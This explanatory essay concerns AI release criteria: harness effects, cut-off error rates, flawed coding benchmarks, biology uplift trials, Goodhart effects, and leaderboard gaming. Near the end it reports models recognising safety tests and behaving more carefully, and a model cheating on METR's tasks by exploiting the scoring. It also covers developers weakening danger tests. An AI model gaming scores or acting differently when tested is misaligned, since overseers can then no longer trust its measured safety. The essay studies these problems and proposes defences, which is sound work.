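A harness is the software that presents each task to the model, passes on its actions and manages its memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the same model's results in two harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so it does not test for danger, but the comparison shows how much a harness can affect results.

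In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (score and approximate cost) | Harness with OpenAI's features (score and approximate cost) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,000 | 98.6% for $17,000 |
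| High | 54.8% for $41,000 | 99.9% for $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,000 | 98.0% for $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% for $50,000 | 96.7% for $23,000 |

With OpenAI's features and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than its best result in the standard harness. The effect of a budget cap also depends on the harness. A cap of $25,000 would have allowed every run in the right-hand column and none in the left.

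OpenAI had found the same effect with an earlier model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the standard harness and 38.3% with the two memory features turned on. The standard harness had been discarding the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time.

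Readers easily overlook such differences. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, gives the 99.9% figure near the top, and many outlets compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this mistake in its launch coverage. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

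ARC Prize now reports results with both the minimal harness and the stronger one, on the grounds that they measure different things. Using the same minimal harness for every model is a fair way to compare companies. For a release criterion, the stronger harness matters more, because an attacker will use whatever features the company sells. A developer keen to launch could run its danger tests with the minimal harness and truthfully describe it as neutral. Testers can also check their set-up by first reproducing published results, as the Center for AI Safety did with OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* also documents the hardware, since that may affect scores on coding tests.

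ARC-AGI-3 also shows why "human level" needs a definition. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set its baseline at the median number of actions taken by the people who completed each level, which excludes everyone who failed. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. A human-level cut-off could therefore mean a score of about 50% or one close to 100%.

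### How often a cut-off gives the wrong answer

Even with every item fixed, a test of 50 tasks is a small sample. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it would solve at least half of all tasks of this kind, and the 50 are a random selection. If its true success rate is p, the chance that it reaches the cut-off is

P(X ≥ 25) = Σ C(50, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 25 to 50,

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of 50. A model with a true rate of 45%, which should pass, reaches 25 about 28% of the time. One with a true rate of 55%, which should not, falls short about 20% of the time.

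A safety margin is created by setting the cut-off below the level of real concern. This reduces missed dangers but increases false alarms, whereas adding tasks to the test reduces both.

| Cut-off | True rate 45%, wrongly held back | True rate 55%, wrongly released |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 of 50 | 28% | 20% |
| 23 of 50 | 50% | 8% |
| 20 of 50 | 80% | 1% |
| 100 of 200 | 9% | 7% |
| 95 of 200 | 26% | 1% |

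Where to put the cut-off depends on how bad each error is. Take only those two kinds of model. Each solved task is 0.55/0.45, or 11/9, times as likely to come from the dangerous one, and each failed task is 9/11 times as likely. After k solved tasks out of 50, the evidence for danger is therefore (11/9)²ᵏ⁻⁵⁰. Holding the model back is the cheaper choice when

(11/9)²ᵏ⁻⁵⁰ × prior odds of danger × (cost of a missed danger ÷ cost of a false alarm) ≥ 1.

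If dangerous and acceptable models are equally common and the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is the original 25. If missing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as holding back an acceptable one, the cut-off falls to 20. With the same weighting and 200 tasks, it is 95. The last two cut-offs miss the dangerous model about equally often, but the longer test holds back 26% of the acceptable models, while the shorter one holds back 80%. A developer who needs a cautious cut-off therefore has good reason to pay for more tasks.

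The prior odds can matter as much as how bad each kind of error is. If safe models outnumber dangerous ones ten to one, a missed danger has to be a hundred times as bad as a false alarm to justify a cut-off of 20. People who argue about the cut-off may disagree about the odds or about how much worse a missed danger is, and writing down both numbers would let them find out which.

A low cut-off is also easier to defend if reaching it only means that the developer must run another 150 tasks, because a false alarm then takes some weeks and computing time instead of blocking the launch.

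These error rates are probably too low, because tasks resemble one another. Suppose the 50 tasks come in ten groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between results within a group. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, so the test is about as informative as 17 independent tasks. The two error rates at a cut-off of 25 then rise to roughly 37% and 31%. Running the same tasks repeatedly doesn't solve this, because it averages out random variation in the model's results on each task but not the variation that comes from which tasks happen to be in the test.

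The margin should also allow for improvements made after the test. The guidance METR lists includes a research outline on how large that allowance should be. If experience suggests that better tools will add ten percentage points to a model's success rate over the following year, a developer worried about a 50% success rate should set the cut-off at 40%, before making any allowance for chance. METR's template also requires a new evaluation at least every six months, and for any model trained with four times the effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) of the last one tested.

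### Tests that reject correct answers

These sums assume that a failed task shows the model could not do it. OpenAI's audits of two popular coding benchmarks show how often that can be wrong.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems from public Python projects. The model sees a description of the problem and writes a fix, which hidden tests then check. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82.

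Many of the audited problems had hidden tests that were very precise about details with no bearing on whether the software worked. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One test tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix under any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description did not mention. One of these problems came from a code change that fixed three faults, but its description covered only one.

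The benchmark also had the opposite fault, because some of the answers were in the models' training data. All the frontier models OpenAI examined, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, it reproduced a setting that the hidden tests required, which it had learned in training from the project's release notes.

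Flawed tests lower a score and exposure raises it, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel. If nobody could honestly pass the 82 flawed problems, the best honest score would be about 84%. A danger cut-off of 85% would then catch only a model that had memorised answers. This could matter in practice, since Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* lists a hard subset of SWE-bench Verified among the evaluations for its threshold on automated AI research. Flawed problems are likely to collect in a hard subset, because a test that rejects correct answers makes a problem look hard.

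OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks (27.4%) to be broken, while human engineers counted 249 (34.1%). An outside audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimates that 15 to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

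The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 27 to 34% of the tasks are broken, the model with that score must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 8 to 14% of the set. Some broken tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers found this flaw in 9.4% of tasks, and the automated review found it in 4.1%. The passes on other broken tasks may reflect good guesses about what the project's maintainers wanted, or memorized solutions.

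A similar share of bad tasks would badly distort the results of version (c). Suppose 15 of the 50 tasks reject every correct answer. The model then has to solve 25 of the remaining 35, or 71%. A model with a true success rate of 55% would miss the cut-off about 96% of the time, compared with 20% if all the tasks were sound.

Auditing the tasks helps, but an audit can be one-sided. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI examined only problems that its model often failed, so it was bound to find mostly reasons why scores were too low. A developer running a danger test would rather look for reasons why scores were too high. The specification should therefore require an audit of both solved and unsolved tasks, and define in advance how removing tasks affects the cut-off. If auditors remove 15 tasks, for instance, the cut-off could drop to 18 of the remaining 35.

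### A careful trial with no clear answer

For biological danger, the most direct evidence comes from uplift trials. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public one. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a smaller Anthropic trial with groups of 8 to 10 people, who had up to two days to write a plan and did no laboratory work.

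Before the participants began, the researchers registered completion of all three core tasks as the primary endpoint, the one result by which they would judge the trial. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Other results favored the AI group. It did better on four of the five individual tasks and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%.

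The trial was less informative than its size suggests, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for 18.8% to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Models have also improved since, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model, so people with newer models or more practice might do better.

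A release criterion could turn these results into opposite verdicts.

| Wording | Verdict on these results |
| --- | --- |
| Hold the model back if a trial shows a statistically significant rise in completed sequences | Release |
| Hold it back if it probably raises novices' success | Hold, at 85.5% |
| Release it only if a trial rules out a doubling of success | Hold, since the interval reaches 2.62 |

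The choice among them determines who has to prove what. Under the wording in the top row, a developer benefits from running a small trial. If a model raised success from 10% to 40%, a trial with ten people in each group would fail to produce a significant result about 70% of the time.

Requiring developers to rule out a doubling reverses that incentive, but it takes a much larger trial. If about 6.6% of people succeed without AI and the model makes no difference, a developer would need around 460 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling. That is six times the size of this trial, which took eight weeks to run and about six more months to publish. No company will wait that long for each model. Trials could be smaller if the endpoint measured partial progress, such as how far each participant gets through the procedure, provided the researchers name it beforehand.

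A criterion should therefore state what the developer must do by default when a result is unclear, since unclear results will be common. Under METR's template, a developer that can't rule out a dangerous capability must apply the safeguards that the capability would require, or halt until it can. Anthropic followed similar reasoning when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections as a "precautionary and provisional" step (Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). This default seems right for severe harms as long as the safeguards are fairly narrow, such as filters on a few biological topics. It is much harder to defend if the only safeguard is to cancel the release, because nearly every capable model would then go unreleased for lack of a large enough trial.

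METR's template also suggests publishing two scores for each danger. If a model scores below the lower one, the developer is confident that it lacks the capability. The higher one is the developer's best estimate of how a dangerous model would score. The developer acknowledges that a result between the two is unclear, and the default applies.

### Do testers keep to their plans?

Medical researchers have long experience of specifying a test before seeing its results. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required them to publicly register a trial and its primary endpoint before enrolling patients, because the same data can support very different conclusions. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one trial using eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of bleeding in the two groups,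 ranged from 0.23, a large effect, to 0.94, almost no effect.

Registration has not stopped researchers from changing endpoints. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 27 studies that compared registered endpoints with published ones. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy between the two. Among studies that looked only at endpoints registered in advance, the median was 41%. The percentages varied widely between studies, partly because the studies counted discrepancies differently.

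Later studies found similar rates. Of the gastroenterology trials in *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, 26.7% had a major discrepancy, most often a change in when the researchers measured the result. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome and Reported Intervention Effect* found changed endpoints in 33.4% of trials across many fields, and those trials reported larger effects. In *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer*, 23 of 101 trials had switched endpoints, and none of the published articles mentioned the switch.

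Some of these changes had good reasons, so a discrepancy does not prove bias. Where Jones and colleagues could determine the direction of the changes, about half favoured a statistically significant result. Of nine studies that checked whether discrepancies were related to commercial funding, eight found no clear relationship and one found fewer discrepancies in industry trials. Perhaps companies are more careful because drug regulators read their protocols. If so, we could expect the same care from AI developers only if a comparable body read their protocols.

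A public registry for danger tests would at least let outsiders compare the plan with the report, though judging by the colorectal trials, someone probably has to be assigned to do so. The registry would also have to record dates reliably, since researchers registered 49 of those 101 trials only after the trials had begun.

Changes will sometimes be necessary. Hong and colleagues relaxed a pipetting requirement on the second day of their trial because too few people could meet it, and lowered a required quantity of DNA before anyone had submitted a sample. They disclosed both changes, and an independent statistician had assigned participants to groups so that almost none of the staff knew who had AI. A company testing its own model could copy much of this by having someone outside the release team withhold the scores until the team had settled any changes.

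A strict rule against late analysis would also have excluded the estimate of 1.42, which the researchers had not planned. Such a rule would be proper for a new drug, because the maker wants to show an effect and unplanned analyses give it extra chances to find one. A developer testing for danger usually hopes to find nothing, so its criterion could accept unplanned findings as grounds for delaying a release or adding safeguards, but accept only the registered analysis as grounds for clearing the model.

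## How stated metrics are gamed and what makes gaming harder

A developer can register its test plan, follow it exactly and still publish a misleading score. This can happen without dishonesty if the developer releases the version of the model that scored best.

### Four ways a measure loses its meaning

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms of the law, which often occur together. In each, someone relies on a proxy, a measure that stands in for a goal.

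| Form | What goes wrong | Example from a release criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regressional | Selecting a high score also selects good luck | A company trains ten versions of a model and releases the one that refused the most harmful test requests. Part of its lead is chance |
| Extremal | The proxy tracks the goal in the ordinary range but not far outside it | Models that refuse 95% of harmful requests are safer than those that refuse 80%. A model pushed to 99.9% also refuses nurses' questions about overdoses |
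| Causal | Somebody raises the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal | Models that do well on a laboratory-safety quiz tend to give safer advice. A company trains its model to answer multiple-choice quizzes, and the advice stays the same |
| Adversarial | Somebody with a different goal exploits the proxy | A developer that wants to launch halves the budget for a hacking test |

Only the adversarial form is clearly gaming. The other three can mislead a company that sincerely wants a safe model. Manheim and Garrabrant write that the regressional form "cannot be avoided", because no practical measure is exact. Adding tasks to a test reduces this effect but does not stop a developer from deliberately weakening the test.

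Extremal effects can come from a rule of thumb based on too few cases, or from a real change in how the system behaves beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low above the speed it was designed for. A set of 50 hacking tasks has a similar limit, since two models that both solve 49 may differ greatly in what they could do to a real network.

The adversarial form includes the "cobra effect", named after a probably apocryphal story in which people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Similarly, if a regulator gave developers credit for every security flaw they fixed before release, developers would have a reason to leave easy flaws in early versions.

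### How much luck helps the winner

If a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model, and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will overstate that version's quality by about 3 points on average. According to a University of Washington table, the highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.54 × 2 is about 3.

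The errors are rarely independent, because versions of one model tend to fail the same questions. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, then

expected overstatement = standard error × eₙ × √(1 − ρ),

where eₙ is the expected highest of n independent draws.

| Versions tested | eₙ | Overstatement if errors are independent | Overstatement if ρ = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points | 0.6 points |
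| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 points | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |

Outsiders usually don't know how many versions a company tested (n) or how correlated their scores were (ρ), because companies keep the losing versions private. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related versions can need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. Even a company that has all the data can use the wrong correlation. In one family of small models, the correlation was 0.90 when Yang and Chen pooled all the questions, but 0.46 on the combined score that determined the ranking. That score gave equal weight to a test with 14,042 questions and one with 1,319, and the shorter test accounted for 91% of the random variation.

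A company in a hurry would select the version with the lowest score on a danger test. Suppose a model passes if it solves fewer than 25 out of 50 hacking tasks. A model that can solve 55% of such tasks has about a 20% chance of passing. If the company tests ten versions with this same ability, each on a fresh set of tasks, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The company could then release that version and truthfully report that it passed.

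Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much luck inflates the top score on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly ranked the models on random subsets of the tasks and measured how far each subset's winner exceeded its own score on the full benchmark. The inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that OpenAI has since abandoned, the two models tied for first scored 79.2%, which was about 0.9 points too high by this estimate. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

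This bias comes from chance, so keeping the tasks secret doesn't remove it. A larger test reduces it, but halving the inflation takes four times as many tasks. Choosing the version on one half of the tasks and reporting its score on the other half addresses the bias without adding tasks. When Xu and colleagues did this, they found that the leader's first score was wrong by 2.38 points on average and that their correction reduced the error to 0.73.

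*Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) gives a small example from outside language models, in a competition to measure muscles in ultrasound images. One entry used the best of about 20 attempted corrections. That correction improved the public score by 0.00921 but worsened the score on hidden data by 0.00025. The public score was still somewhat informative, since a change moved both scores in the same direction in 69% of 65 comparisons.

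### When more optimisation makes things worse

If luck is the only source of error in a score, the chosen model will be less good than it looks, but stronger selection should still find better models. With real measures, stronger selection can fail to do so. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI, is the classic demonstration.

Developers often train chat models with a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. To avoid paying for huge numbers of human ratings, Gao and colleagues used one large reward model in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of them. They then optimised a chat model against a proxy and measured how the gold reward changed.

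In the simpler of their two methods, best-of-n, the chat model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. They measured how far this moves the output from where it started as

d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n),

and found that the gold reward followed

R = d × (α − β × d),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The gold reward rises at first, peaks at d = α/2β, and then falls, while the proxy's own score continues to climb. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing from 10 answers gives a gold reward of 0.83 and choosing from about 150 gives the maximum of 1. Choosing from 60,000 gives 0.66, so all that extra searching produces a worse answer than picking from ten. They fitted the curve on data up to n = 1,000 and it correctly predicted the result at 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a curve of a slightly different shape that also rose and fell.

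Proxies with more parameters or more training data held up better. Larger chat models didn't over-optimise more than smaller ones. Gao and colleagues note that ordinary random error cannot explain the decline, so either another Goodhart effect or more extreme errors must have caused it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the case of extreme errors mathematically. The Goodhart effect is weak if errors follow a normal distribution, but if very large errors are common enough compared with very large real differences, a higher score among the top scorers predicts a worse result.

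Later work has found the same pattern in more settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train no separate reward model. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* describes the decline in many simulated environments. But the size of the effect is still hard to predict. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues never found a clean law for how the effect's size depends on the amount of preference data.

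None of these experiments involved a release decision, so they can't show where a refusal rate or a hacking score would peak. But they give a company a reason to keep at least one measure that it never trains on or uses to choose between versions, because otherwise it would see only rising scores on the measures it optimizes.

### Publishing only the best result

The best-documented dispute over selective reporting concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website that rates models by asking visitors to vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that the site let developers test several unnamed versions in private and publish a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to Llama 4, and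 Google tested 10 between January and March 2025.

To measure how much this helped, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap was noise. That is true, but a developer that can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. With margins of about 20 points either way, each score's standard error is around 10 points, and two identical models would differ by about 11 points on average.

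The larger disagreement is about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated it but report the result inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that they had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimated an advantage of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, which would shrink as visitors cast new votes. The formula above gives the same figure if the standard error is about 5 points, which is plausible for that many votes. If the site keeps the old votes in the total, an equal number of new ones would halve the bias.

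LMArena also argued that private testing is good because it helps developers find their best model. The site's first response did not convince the programmer Simon Willison, who wrote that letting companies withhold their lower scores gives them a reason to game the system and hides how well their models really perform.

Neither side is neutral. Several of the researchers disclose that they worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and the site depends on the developers it ranks. The data show that Meta had an opportunity and an incentive to benefit from luck, but not that it tested 27 versions for that purpose. Companies often have several candidates near the end of development and need some way to choose.

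The most useful sign of selective reporting is a drop from the score published at launch to the score on fresh data. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every result and suggested limiting each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. Publishing everything would reveal unreleased products and might discourage companies from testing early. Under its policy dated April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena still lets a developer test several private versions and sends the results only to that developer. Arena marks a released model's score as preliminary until it has enough new votes. Once the test of a public model begins, nobody can stop it or withhold the result.

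A release criterion could require the developer to list every version it put through the danger test, including abandoned ones. An inspector could check the list against computing records. This would take little work, but the developer would have to keep records of experiments it might rather discard.

### Training towards the test

Meta's Llama 4 is also the clearest example of fitting a model to its test. Meta entered one version on the leaderboard and released a different one for download. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard's operators, who said the entered version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. They then added the downloadable version and published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could judge for themselves. Meta therefore adjusted the model on purpose, but the label included the word "Experimental",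 and the operators described the problem as a different interpretation of the policy.

To measure how much such training can help, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena examples in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. The objection is fair, although rankings on the two tests are very similar.

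A developer can also learn about a hidden test from its scores. If changing one answer raises the score, the new answer is right, and a hundred such attempts could reveal much about a hundred questions. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) calls this a slow information leak and gives ARC Prize as an example. By 2024, its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, therefore shows entrants their scores on one part of the hidden data and decides the winner on another. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) describes a contest in which some teams in the public top 100 fell sharply in the final ranking and other teams rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places.

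A developer might game a test for dangerous capabilities by training the model to fail its particular tasks. A tester could detect this by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as names or file layouts. If the model fails the original tasks but solves the altered ones, the low score understated its ability. Writing good variants takes expert time, and small changes sometimes make a task harder by accident. A tester can also limit leaks about the test by reporting only whether the model reached the cut-off, but then a developer that honestly wants to make the model safer learns much less about what to fix.

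### Counting ability as safety

A safety score can also rise because of a real improvement in general ability that has little to do with safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with measures of general ability across dozens of models and found that many of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with both general ability and training compute. A company could therefore train a larger model in the usual way and present its higher "safety" scores as progress on safety.

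If a safety score had a correlation of 0.8 with general ability, to use a hypothetical figure, general ability would account for 64% of the variation in the score (0.8²). A fairer measure would give a model credit only for safety gains beyond what its general ability predicts. If a 10-point increase in general ability usually comes with an 8-point increase in the safety score, a new model that gains 10 points in ability and 9 in safety would get credit for one point.

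The correlations show that companies could mislead people this way and have a reason to, but not that any company meant to. Some of the overlap is also legitimate. A model that understands medicine better will give less dangerous advice, which benefits patients whatever the improvement is called. Subtracting the expected gain could make such work look worthless. This method also requires results from many comparable models, and the relationship may change as models improve.

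Benchmark designers can try to measure honesty separately from accuracy. The MASK benchmark, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in 2025, establishes what a model believes and then tests whether it contradicts those beliefs under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. A developer citing such a test as evidence for a safeguard would have a stronger case than one citing general accuracy.

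The criticism applies when a company offers a safety score as a reason to release a model despite its abilities. It doesn't apply to dangerous-capability tests such as the 50 hacking tasks, because scores on those tests are supposed to rise with ability.

### When a low score is convenient

Weak elicitation may be the easiest kind of gaming, because the developer only has to stop trying to draw out the model's full capabilities. Public evidence shows how large the effect could be, but no developer is publicly known to have weakened a test for dangerous capabilities on purpose.

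When GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, OpenAI had a commercial reason to investigate. It found that the test software was discarding the model's reasoning, and it nearly tripled the score by changing two settings. If the same fault had lowered the score on a hacking test, OpenAI would have had no commercial reason to look for it, and its staff might sincerely have believed the low result.

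An inspector can look for this by comparing the effort a developer put into different tests. If it spent 2,000 staff hours on the benchmarks in its launch announcement and 80 on its danger tests, the danger scores deserve less trust. Another sign is that, within weeks of release, outside users get much better performance from the model than the developer reported.

A criterion could therefore require the danger test to use the best set-up in any of the company's published results. It could also name an outside team to repeat the test for 30 days after release, with the original budget, and treat a score above the cut-off as a breach. A developer that underestimated its own model would then risk being found in breach. Ideally, the outside team would also have access, starting before launch, to a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Such a version is dangerous if stolen, so the testers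 need tight security, which limits how many there can be.

### Models that notice the test

Models can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that during some safety tests the model wrote that it thought it was being tested. A model that behaves more carefully when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. If it recognised nine tests in ten and misbehaved only in the tenth, its measured rate of misbehaviour would be a tenth of the real rate.

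A model can also game a metric by exploiting the scoring system instead of doing the task, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it cheated on METR's software tasks.

It's unclear what "intent" would mean for the model. There is no public evidence that any developer trained a model to recognise safety tests. A model could learn to do this by accident, for instance if its training included many conversations that resemble tests. But a company that benefits from the good results has less reason to investigate.

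Testers can compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in records of real use. They can also check its written reasoning or internal workings for signs that it has recognised the test. Using real conversations raises privacy problems, and more realistic tests take longer to build. Trying to train a model not to behave differently in tests is also risky, because it might stop mentioning that it has noticed a test but still act on it.

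### Volkswagen and the English hospitals

Volkswagen deliberately built diesel cars that behaved differently when they were being tested, and AI developers might accidentally build models that do the same. US regulators tested cars in a laboratory on a published driving cycle. Volkswagen's software detected the test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

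Researchers at West Virginia University helped uncover Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests by using portable equipment to measure the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. The US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company in September 2015, and it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017. The cheating was clearly deliberate, because engineers had to write software for it.

The agency responded by telling manufacturers that it would add tests without disclosing what they were. The European Union began to require road tests in 2017. These are much harder to cheat because they are less predictable, but traffic, hills and weather also make their results less consistent, so the EU at first allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road.

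The English hospital targets are a more useful comparison for most release criteria, because they did a lot of good as well as causing gaming. From 2001, the government gave hospitals and ambulance services star ratings that depended heavily on a few waiting times, and managers with poor ratings could lose their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that the share of patients spending more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. Ambulance services were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and the paper reports that the lowest rate among them rose from about 40% to nearly 70% within a few years.

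Some of the improvement existed only in the records. Inspectors found that about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times to bring them under eight minutes. Some hospitals left patients waiting in ambulances outside the building, because the four-hour limit applied only from when they came in. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that measured work will crowd out unmeasured work, and this happened at a Bristol eye hospital. It met its target for new patients by delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 people lost some of their sight.

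The altered ambulance records are good evidence of intent, but the eye hospital's managers may have followed the incentive without thinking about who would suffer. Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the national improvement was real, because the government had barely audited the figures. Carol Propper and colleagues later compared England with Scotland, which did not use the same penalties, and concluded in 2008 that the English regime had shortened long waits for planned treatment. A target that some people game may still help many patients, so gaming alone is not a good reason to abandon it.

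### Making gaming harder

The simplest defence is to keep the test questions secret while publishing the threshold. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is building a testbed on this principle. NIST's *AITE Overview* explains that outside organisations supply unpublished data and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests. NIST publishes the test plan, the scoring method and the results for every submitted system, which also makes it difficult to hide a bad score.

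The testbed is far from a release test. NIST (2026) launched it in July with three tests and results from a single model. The tests cover tuning quantum devices, checking genetic data and recognising emergencies in images, and none measures a dangerous ability. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that wants to hide a weakness can decline to take part. NIST's *FAQs* warn that performance on these tasks may not carry over to new ones. A government could still borrow the arrangement, in which one body holds the data and every developer takes the same test.

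Random selection makes preparation less useful. If a developer has learned 50 tasks and the test always uses those 50, it knows the whole test. If the tester draws 50 at random from a pool of 500, the developer will have seen only about 5 of them. The disadvantages are the work of writing 450 more tasks and the chance of an unusually easy or difficult draw. A tester can reduce that chance by sorting the pool by difficulty and drawing a fixed number from each level. Bevan and Hood also recommended making assessments less predictable, for much the same reason.

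Using several indicators helps most when their weaknesses differ. If a developer has an independent 50% chance of distorting each of three tests undetected, it will succeed on all three only one time in eight. But a small testing budget lowers every score, so three hacking tests with the same budget may offer little more protection than one. A combination of a hacking test, an attack on a realistic network and a review of records from actual use would be better. Adding tests also increases the number of false alarms.

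Outside testers have less reason to want a particular result, as long as the developer doesn't choose them, pay them or decide what they may publish. This independence matters more when the tests are hidden, because outsiders can't inspect the questions for favouritism. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on organisations that keep all or part of their evaluation process private. If the company that writes the questions also sells training data to developers, it has a reason to favour its customers.

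Rotation limits the damage from leaks, because each task is soon retired. It also makes scores harder to compare over time, since a model may score higher this year only because the new tasks are easier. Examination boards deal with this by reusing some old questions in each new exam. A tester could keep ten tasks from the previous round and use them to adjust the cut-off, but those ten would be the most useful to anyone trying to game the test, because they will be used again.

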